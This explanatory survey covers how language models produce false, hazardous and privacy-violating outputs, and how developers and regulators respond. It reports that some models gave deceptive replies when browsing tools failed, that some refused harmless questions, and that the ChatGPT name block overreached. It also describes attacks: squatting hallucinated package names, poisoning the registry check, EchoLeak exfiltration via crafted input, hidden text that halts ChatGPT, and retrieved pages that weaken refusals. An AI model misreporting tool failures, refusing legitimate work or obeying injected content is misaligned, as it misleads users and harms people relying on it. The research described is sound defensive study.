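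### Invented software packages

Unlearning has reduced one kind of falsehood without stopping the model from answering. Models that write code sometimes recommend nonexistent packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. An attacker can register an invented package name, upload malicious code under it, and wait for programmers or AI agents to install it. The falsehood is therefore a security risk even when the rest of the code is correct.

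Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, had a model write code and list the packages it needed, then checked every name against a copy of PyPI, the main registry for the Python language. Training made the invented names less probable and the real ones more probable, while a third term steadied the rest of the text. They then had the model reword the prompts and repeated the cycle. They used 20 prompts chosen to provoke many inventions and tested the result on 40 new wordings. The results, in per cent, were:

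| Model | Invented packages, before | After | Coding score, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 21.2 | 2.6 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion parameters | 27.8 | 6.1 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Gradient ascent on the invented names alone reduced their rate to 7.2 and 13.8 per cent, with almost no change in coding ability. For the larger model, a developer therefore has to choose between fewer invented names and better code. In the smaller model, predictions on general instructions also changed, about 70 per cent as much as those on packages, while predictions on ordinary code hardly changed.

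Much of the benefit in the smaller model came from combining suppression of invented package names with promotion of real ones. Making the invented names less probable left 12.4 per cent of recommendations invented, and making the real names more probable left 12.1 per cent. Doing both left 2.6 per cent. In one case the model had recommended "wsgi" and "asgi", plausible names that did not belong to real packages. During training, their probability fell towards zero, while that of two real packages, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose to near certainty. In the larger model, most of the benefit came from suppression, which left 7.1 per cent of names invented when used alone.

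Spracklen and colleagues describe hallucinations as behaviour spread throughout the model, not as separate facts to forget. Their method does not involve searching for the training text behind an invented name, and there may be none. Instead, it generates new mistakes, checks them and trains the model on the results of those checks. This is closer to the preference tuning experiments that rewarded correct answers than to deleting someone's data, so its success does not support the idea that every fault comes from a training sample that should be removed.

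The method also depends on conditions that most falsehoods do not meet. A program can check a registry immediately to see whether a package exists, and a programming task usually has some real package that would work. An invented person, by contrast, has no real birthday for the method to make more probable. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to bibliographies and formal proofs, where a program can also check the answer, but they exclude open-ended factual claims.

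A check for truth also can't identify hazardous outputs or privacy violations. Zhang and colleagues use unsupported statements to decide which parts of a model to edit, and they acknowledge that choosing accurate content for removal requires separate information about policy or the content's source. They add that when a model errs because it lacks knowledge, it may be right to correct it rather than make it forget.

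With software packages, the same blind spot could make a method for reducing falsehoods hazardous. If an attacker registers an invented package name before the developer copies the registry, the check marks that name as valid, and training then makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a copy of the registry already screened for malicious entries.

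## Experiments with retrieval

Spracklen and colleagues could correct invented package names because a registry outside the model listed the real ones. Retrieval uses outside sources for other facts too. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, divide retrieval into four steps: writing a search query, finding documents, adding text from them to the model's input, and writing an answer. In many products, the model first chooses whether to search.

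A simple search program ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A high rank therefore means that a passage is about the right subject, but not that it is true, safe or fit for this user to read. Each fault can enter at any step:

| Step | False output | Hazardous output | Privacy-violating output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | The model relies on an outdated memory and does not search | The query asks for a dangerous procedure | The query asks for a private detail, or reveals one about the user |
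| Documents | The top page is wrong or old | A page contains the procedure | A public page contains a home address |
| Passages | The system omits the passage with the right answer | The topic weakens the model's refusal | Harmless details about one person add up |
| Answer | The model misreads the passage | The model adds dangerous details from memory | The model gives the detail to someone with no claim to it |

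### Fewer errors with search

Search makes answers to factual questions much more accurate. For *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose latest version reports tests from August 2026, Kale asked four models 783 questions about facts from before their training data ended, first without search and then with it. Another 288 questions had answers that had changed since then, such as who now runs a company. Each model could search at most twice per question. The percentages of right answers were:

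| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search | Newer facts, search | Newer facts, separate Google search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 85.3 |

On older facts, search cut GPT-5's errors from about 25 to about 9 per 100 questions. On newer facts, most failures came from badly written queries or poorly chosen sources, and fewer came from misusing the retrieved text. A separate program that searched Google scored 19 to 25 points higher than the models' built-in search, so the right answers were available online.

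The models also became more confident when they could search, and their calibration got worse. Search reduced errors but left readers with less reliable warning of those that remained.

OpenAI's tests show similar gains. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 55 per cent of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly without the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues report in *HalluHard* (2026) that it can reach 95.1 per cent with web search, and they consider the test to have little room left to measure improvement. The same model's rate of false claims in biographies of notable people was 3.7 per cent without browsing (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0 per cent with it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*).

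### Real sources, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues built a harder test from questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each with two follow-up questions. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging system then looked up the sources and checked whether each one existed and supported the claim. For code, it checked whether the packages and functions were real. The error rates, in per cent, were:

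| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all four fields | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| Research: wrong reference | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Research: source does not support the claim | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |

Search removed most of the wrong references, but half of GPT-5.2's research claims still lacked support in the source it cited. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to research papers being available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

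These rates are probably higher than the share of false statements, because a claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and newer models have replaced both models tested. Even so, a real source can make a false claim more convincing to a reader who checks only that the source exists.

### Choosing when to search

A model that does not search when it should may state an outdated fact or decline a question it could have answered. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this with 200 general questions and 200 about news from two days in November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 per cent of the news questions and only 1 per cent of the general ones. Mistral Small did not search on 152 of the 191 news questions with usable results. It declined to answer 90 of these,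 citing a lack of information, although it searched on the other 39 and got 38 right.

Part of the difference between models may come from their instructions. Mistral Small and Grok 4 Fast were told to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini did not receive that instruction because of a programming error. The wording of the questions also mattered. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one general question did. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on news questions with such a cue and about 0.58 on those without. A question without a cue, such as "Who runs this company?", may still have an answer that changed recently.

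*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports more favourable results. Across 1,000 prompts, the answers that models gave without searching scored higher on every measure of quality than the answers they gave after searching, so the models seem to skip searches mostly when they can answer well without them.

Search can also make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Models abstained much more reliably when the retrieved text indicated that there was no answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that unhelpful passages made models overconfident, and that models might also refuse questions they could have answered from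 memory.

Models can also produce falsehoods when a search fails. OpenAI ran browsing tests in which the model's tools were disabled or returned errors. Its older o3 model gave deceptive replies in 61 per cent of these tests, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so in 11 per cent. Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs to recognize its own uncertainty both to know when to search and to decide whether to trust a page over its memory. If so, a model with retrieval still needs to be good at telling which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

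### Safe documents and unsafe answers

The same passages that reduce falsehoods can weaken a model's refusals. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models became markedly less safe with the paragraphs. The researchers also had two models, one of them among the eleven, judge whether the paragraphs contained harmful answers. The percentages of unsafe answers for four of the models were:

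| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe documents had the strongest effect, but they were rare. Only 5.3 per cent of the retrieved sets contained one, so Llama's overall rate of unsafe answers was 0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5, or about 9.2 per cent. About four-fifths of its unsafe answers came after safe documents.

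An and colleagues found two patterns in these answers. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, as when it turned a passage on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. Other times it added dangerous material from its memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over well to summarizing sources.

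Some of the "safe" documents may have been less harmless than the label suggests, because a document counted as unsafe only if both judging models flagged it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, avoided this problem by choosing the documents themselves. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and supplied either the article with the answer, articles on the same topic without it, or unrelated articles. The percentages of questions that the models answered correctly were:

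| Model | No documents | Answer supplied | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Supplying the answer made every model far more likely to give it. Articles on the same topic had a clear effect only on Qwen. Its share of correct answers hardly rose, but safety classifiers flagged more of its replies as harmful. One of its replies contained a statement that the documents lacked the information, followed by dangerous instructions.

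Nawal and colleagues found a broader effect with web pages. They rated replies from eight open models for harm, from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a page, 2.91 with pages that supported the harmful act and 2.25 with pages that argued or warned against it. With unrelated pages, the average over all the harmful requests was 1.72. Warning pages had a much smaller effect on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet (0.07 to 0.09 points), but the effect reached 0.61 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

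The harmful details were often missing from the warning pages, and hiding topic-specific words restored refusals. Nawal and colleagues infer that a relevant page activates related knowledge in the weights. They also found that a model was less likely to refuse a harmful request once it had fetched a page in response, perhaps because fetching was already a step towards complying. Separating fetching from answering lowered the average harm score from 2.66 to 2.44.

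*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that refusal rates fell on all four of its tests when models could retrieve documents, and that adding safety instructions usually reversed only part of the drop.

### Refusals that depend on poor search

A model may refuse a harmful request only because the retrieved documents lack the answer, so better retrieval can remove the refusal. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Phi-4 about a violent method described in a book, it declined on safety grounds. Given documents about gardening, it declined because they did not mention the book. Both replies count as safe, but the second depends on the documents being irrelevant. Across the five models, refusals for lack of information generally became more common as the documents became less relevant. A developer who counted these as safety refusals would overestimate how safe the system will be once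 its search improves.

Gemma-7B's low rate of unsafe answers in the study by An and colleagues has a similar explanation. The model was bad at using documents, and it also refused 22 per cent of a set of harmless questions.

Retrieved text can also make models refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixed harmful passages with clean ones and asked harmless questions, such as how to design a secure application. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 per cent of them, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 per cent. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because the models were instructed to use only the supplied passages, and if all of those were harmful, they may not have contained an answer. The test did not distinguish between a model saying it must not answer and a model saying the question could not be answered.

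### Personal data in a separate store

Retrieval lets a developer delete personal data in a way that model weights do not allow. If a clinic keeps its patients' phone numbers in a document store and never trains the model on them, it can delete one patient's record without affecting the others. Unlike unlearning, retrieval also lets the system check who is asking before it searches, so it can give the number to a nurse but not to a stranger.

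After a deletion, the assistant can truthfully reply that it has no record. Returning "no record found" from the store should also make the model less likely to invent a number, since models have been found to abstain more when the retrieved text indicates that there is no answer. Returning a notice that the patient's record had been deleted would be worse, because it would reveal that she had been a patient.

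Deleting a record completely removes that copy, but not others. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the same information can survive in search indexes, caches, an assistant's long-term memory and summaries made from the original, and that a later update can bring it back from one of these copies. They therefore distinguish between deleting a record and ending its influence on the whole system, and argue that developers should test again after updates.

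The store itself can leak private documents, which attackers can try to extract through the chatbot that searches it. Xu and colleagues describe EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted input could make a commercial assistant send out data from connected applications. To address a related risk, OpenAI restricts GPT-5's browser to saved copies of web pages once the model has read data from a connected service such as e-mail, so it cannot pass the data to a live website.

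Web search creates a different risk because it lets a model combine details that reveal little separately. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studies how language models assemble public traces of a person in this way. Suppose an anonymous writer lives in a town of 40,000 adults. One post shows that she is a nurse, which fits 1 adult in 50 and leaves 800 people. Another mentions her running club, which 1 in 100 belong to, leaving 8. A photograph shows that she lives in a district with a tenth of the town's population. If the three traits are unrelated, that leaves about one person. No single page identifies her, so a filter that checks pages one at a time would pass them all. To prevent this, the system would have to detect that the task is to identify a private person.

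### What a separate store costs

Moving facts out of a model's weights and into a searchable store makes its accuracy depend on the search. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also gave their five models 1,000 harmless questions. The models got 4 to 10 per cent right from memory and 82 to 92 per cent right with a passage that contained the answer, but only 20 to 33 per cent right with a mixture of useful and distracting passages. An ordinary search could therefore lose most of the benefit that a perfect one would bring. The model that Merullo and colleagues edited to stop recitation still did well on quiz questions when it had a relevant article, so the model itself need not be what limits accuracy.

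A developer could treat dangerous text the same way by keeping it out of training and letting only approved researchers search it. The developer then has to restrict access to the searchable collection itself, because the five models gave the harmful answer 41 to 91 per cent of the time once they had the article. This restriction would not stop users from supplying their own dangerous documents, which a filtered model can still help to interpret.

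### One request with three faults

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant three questions: who runs a small pest-control company, where to find that person, and how to make the toxic gas the company uses. From its training alone, the model would name a director who left two years ago. A search returns three pages. An old news article names the former director. An entry in a public company register names the new director and gives her home address, where she registered the company. A technical manual explains how to produce the gas. All three pages are relevant, and the last two are accurate.

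| Step | Who runs the company | Where to find her | How to make the gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | Search, because the answer may have changed | Look for the company's public contact details | Look only for safety information |
| Documents | Prefer the current register to the old article | Keep the register page, which also has her name | Exclude production manuals |
| Passages | Keep the line with her name | Remove the line with her home address | Screen each passage together with the request |
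| Answer | Check the name against the register | Give the company's contact details | Explain the dangers, and add no production steps from memory |

Some evidence supports screening passages together with the request. When Nawal and colleagues ran a safety filter on web pages alone, it flagged only 39 per cent of those that directly supported a harmful act. When they gave it the request and the page together, it flagged 86 per cent of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. However, the filter relied more on the request than on the page, so the answer still needs a separate check.

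None of these controls could replace the others. A check against reliable sources would correct the director's name, but it would also let through her home address and the instructions for making the gas. A safety filter would block the manual but let through the register, which contains nothing dangerous. A privacy filter that dropped every page with a home address would remove the register, so the assistant would probably name the former director.

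The right answer about the address also depends on who is asking. A court officer delivering legal papers to the director may be entitled to her home address. The director's name would be the same for the officer as for anyone else, and the officer would be no more entitled than other users to the instructions for making the gas.

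## What deployed systems and complaints show

Researchers running an experiment choose which fault to try to fix and then measure the result, but a company often learns of a fault in its product from a complaint and may use whichever fix it can apply fastest. In late November 2024, users noticed one such fix when ChatGPT ended every conversation that included the name David Mayer.

### Names that ChatGPT would not output

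Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT showed an error message or said it could not produce a response, then ended the session.

At least two of these names belonged to people about whom ChatGPT had invented wrongdoing. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed corporate misconduct as a whistleblower, but ChatGPT generated the false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, ChatGPT was already stopping at his name about a month after the threat. Turley, an American law professor, wrote that same April that ChatGPT had made up a sexual harassment scandal about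 him and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. He had not sued, and he said that OpenAI had never contacted him.

The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Ars Technica inferred that similar complaints led to those blocks, but the name of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, was not blocked. A TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters suggested that those people might have asked for limits on information about them. Zittrain has spoken extensively about the right to be forgotten, and Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority.

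OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It also said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. Privacy is an odd reason for blocking Hood's name, since he had complained about a false claim that he served a prison sentence. The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the falsehood, but also from giving the true account of what he had exposed. It filtered text on its way to the user and left the model unchanged. Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still get replies containing all the names.

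The block also affected people who had never complained. Hundreds or thousands of people may share the name David Mayer, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. This is clear overreach, because the list is neither false nor dangerous, and the teacher has every right to it. Strangers could also exploit the block. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner could similarly hide the name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

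### One blocklist for two complaints

OpenAI also routinely responded to both false and private information by blocking it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarizes what the company told four Canadian privacy regulators who investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When someone asked for a correction, OpenAI checked that the statement was about that person and that the model had produced it. If it could not fix the error, it added the person's verified details to a blocklist. When someone asked for deletion, it used the same blocklist and also filtered the details out of future training data. OpenAI said that "untraining" a model was not feasible, because training adjusts billions of weights over many runs and leaves no stored copy to delete.

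OpenAI also has a single request form for false and privacy-violating outputs. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* covers requests about information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. In each case, the remedy is to keep the information out of ChatGPT's replies.

The reviewers, however, have to consider different questions, including whether the information is accurate, how sensitive and how old it is, and whether the person has a public role. A woman whose real home address appears in a reply can argue that the address is sensitive and that she is a private person. A man whom ChatGPT falsely calls a murderer needs reliable evidence that the claim is wrong, because OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts itself. Such evidence may be hard to find, since newspapers do not report that ordinary people are innocent of murder.

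Both kinds of request fail if OpenAI cannot verify that the information relates to the person asking, which is often difficult for someone with a common name. The Canadian regulators criticized this limitation for correction requests. Accepting unverified requests would remove it, but would also block information about more people who share a name. OpenAI has since developed a way to block single details about a public figure instead of everything about them, which should reduce unnecessary blocking.

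### A false murder conviction with true details

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. ChatGPT invented the crimes, but Holmen does have three sons and come from Trondheim, the town in the story. The age gap between the two boys was also roughly right.

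noyb, a privacy organization based in Vienna, filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and it suggested a fine. OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb itself accepted that web search had probably made the false story less likely to recur.

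The true details suggest that the model had memorized facts about Holmen, but he may have supplied some of them himself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that he had already asked about his brother and had other exchanges in the same chat. noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation, so outsiders cannot check what he had typed earlier. The Decoder could not get ChatGPT or four other chatbots to repeat the story. noyb maintained that other accounts could reproduce it, but had published no evidence of this.

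The details could also be correct by chance. About one in 25 Norwegians lives in Trondheim, and about one in eight families with three children has three boys. A model that generated details in those proportions would get both right about once in 200 attempts. That is unlikely for any one person, but many people ask chatbots about themselves, and those whose false stories resemble their lives have the most reason to complain. The complaint is therefore evidence that such an output can occur, but not of how often it occurs or where the details came from.

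Meeting the demand for accurate results could also replace defamation with disclosure of personal information, because a fully accurate description of Holmen would reveal to any stranger where he comes from and how many sons he has.

In late November 2026, noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending, twenty months after filing it. The group had argued that the case belonged in Norway because OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales, but by June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority.

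### Accuracy, rectification and erasure

The complaint rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway. The GDPR treats inaccurate data and unwanted data separately:

| Provision | When it applies | What a block leaves undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Always, even if nobody complains | The false statement may still appear in other products that use the model |
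| Rectification, Article 16 | When a person asks for inaccurate or incomplete data to be corrected | No true statement replaces the false one |
| Erasure, Article 17 | When a person asks for deletion and the company has no sufficient ground to keep the data, whether true or false | The training data and the weights stay as they were |

A block on Hood's name might therefore satisfy none of the three. OpenAI has a reasonable defence on accuracy, because Article 5(1)(d) requires "every reasonable step", not perfection. That defence would be stronger if the block covered every product instead of only ChatGPT. Even then, the block would correct nothing, and whether it erased anything would depend on whether the model itself contained personal data.

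An earlier complaint by noyb, filed in 2024, shows the difficulty with rectification. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure, and OpenAI refused his request to rectify or erase the date, saying it could not correct the data. More than two years later, noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending. Rectifying the birthday would require ChatGPT to give the right date, whereas erasing it would require ChatGPT to give no date at all.

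A task force of European data protection authorities also considers general warnings insufficient. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports its conclusion that OpenAI's transparency measures help users avoid misreading ChatGPT's output but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. noyb similarly objects to companies that spread false information and then "add a small disclaimer", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. A notice under every reply does not tell the reader whether a particular birthday is doubtful. The task force's conclusion about general measures does not settle whether expressing doubt about a specific claim would satisfy the law.

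### Does a model hold personal data?

Regulators disagree about whether a language model contains personal data that could be corrected or erased. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a model stores none, because its weights are not records about people. On this view, people have rights over the system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. Blocking an output could then be enough to remedy it.

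The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter position in its Opinion 28/2024. It accepts that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, but only if the chance of getting that data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case. A model that outputs phone numbers from a leaked mailing list would fail this test, and a filter in one product would not remove them from the model.

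Neither position fits an invented crime well. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* argues against noyb that ChatGPT guesses at a birthday instead of looking it up, so there is no data to correct. This is a good objection to treating the model's weights as a set of incorrect records, but a weaker defence of the reply, which exists as text naming a real man. noyb points out that Holmen's conversation remained available after OpenAI changed the model. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) asks whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The murder story appears factual because it gives a town, a date and a prison sentence.

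People also have to find their data before they can have it corrected or erased. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training, and later complained to the Dutch authority about the answer. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data is not indexed by person, and that searching for an identifier such as an e-mail address would not find every passage about someone. OpenAI found no instance of the complainant's address and agreed to filter their verified details out of future training. The complainant had called this kind of access inadequate but did not reply to the Commission's final letter, so the Commission recorded the dispute as resolved.

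If a search of a model's training text finds nothing, that is some reassurance that the model won't leak private information, but not that it won't state falsehoods, because a model tends to guess about facts missing from that text.

Courts have not settled these questions. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on a procedural point in March 2026 (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine*, 2026). The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*). Legal summaries differ on whether the fine covered inaccuracy. Chiara (2025) lists Article 5(1)(d) among the breaches, but ADVANT Nctm does not. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine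 as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

Canadian regulators disagreed about whether better outputs could make up for how OpenAI had collected its data. The federal regulator considered its concerns conditionally resolved, partly because of OpenAI's new safeguards. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators did not, because their laws require a form of consent that OpenAI had not obtained for text taken from the web. Under that reasoning, training a model on that text without such consent would be unlawful even if the model never produced false statements or leaked private information.

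### How developers divide the work now

OpenAI has moved away from using the blocklist for everything. During the Canadian investigation it described several newer measures, which mostly target one fault at a time:

| Measure | Main target | Possible side effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking names, phone numbers and other details in training text | Leaks | More guessing about the people concerned |
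| Steering the model towards a web search about someone who has asked for a correction | False statements | Repeating private details from a web page |
| Blocking one detail about a public figure | Either | Withholding a detail the public should have |

The experiments with data removal and retrieval imply the side effects, but OpenAI has not published figures for them. The company told the regulators that its masking tool uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. If the tool works well, fewer private phone numbers will reach the model. It would not have prevented the story about Holmen if the model invented the crimes because its training data contained too little about him.

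OpenAI also promised to test a rule that the model would refuse to give the name or date of birth of a public figure's child relative who is not a public figure, even when a current web page contains it. This rule makes the model withhold accurate information it finds on the web, while the correction measure has it search the web so that it can repeat accurate information. A single instruction to prefer well-sourced answers could not produce both results.

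OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, likewise separates honesty from harm. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Privacy has no heading of its own, so a leak presumably falls under one of these five, most likely harm. The document describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, and a developer could still use the same training method for several of these values.

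When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This approach makes sense only for hazardous outputs. If an answer is dangerous because it is correct, a weaker model is likely to give a less dangerous one. But a weaker model would probably make more errors on a question about a little-known composer's birthday. It would also do little to protect a private phone number, because with web search it can copy the number from a page as easily as a stronger model can.

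### What companies measure

Developers report the three faults on scales that are hard to compare. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI measures false outputs by the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with a serious error. It measures replies about personal data, like those involving hate speech and other disallowed content, by how often they comply with its content policy. For biological weapons, it also assesses how much the model could help someone, and it adds safeguards if that capability is high. A reader cannot tell from these figures whether, for example, a large fall in false claims would justify a small rise in leaks.

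The tests for falsehoods also favour well-known people. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its newer tests of GPT-5 include factual questions about people, places and concepts, and prompts to write biographies of notable figures. Notable people appear often in training text, so the error rate for them is probably lower than for someone like Holmen. The regulators found that OpenAI had not assessed the general accuracy of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's statements about individuals. An OpenAI co-founder acknowledged that the company released ChatGPT in 2022 knowing that the model "likes to fabricate things", after limited tests suggested that it was somewhat more factual than its competitors.

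OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 blocked private or sensitive information in 98 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 100 per cent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that the company did not corroborate these figures. The figures covered details such as home addresses, but OpenAI had no measure of how often the models passed on opinions or rumours about people. A 100 per cent blocking rate also doesn't measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests.

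Outsiders can rarely fill these gaps. The Canadian regulators interviewed OpenAI employees and received extensive written evidence, but could not verify the company's estimate that licensed sources supplied less than 1 per cent of its pretraining data. They also removed some passages from the published report. Users have much less information, and usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter.

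### Lists of risks

Official and industry lists of AI risks often put the three faults side by side. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI risks in July 2024 with twelve entries, including separate ones for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for data privacy, and for "confabulation", its term for hallucination. NIST links each action it suggests to particular risks. Some actions apply to several risks, but that does not justify using one filter for all three faults.

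The hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, is better suited to a shared filter. The twelve hazard categories in its AILuminate safety benchmark include indiscriminate weapons, privacy and defamation, but an ordinary falsehood such as a wrong birthday has no category of its own. Meta based the categories of its Llama Guard filters on this list. Llama Guard labels messages safe or unsafe and gives the category of unsafe ones. A developer could use the category to choose a different response for each fault, or ignore it and block everything labelled unsafe.

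Even with the categories, such a filter cannot recognize defamation from the text alone, because the text doesn't show whether the accusation is true. ChatGPT's story about Holmen would be an accurate news summary if it named a man convicted of those murders.
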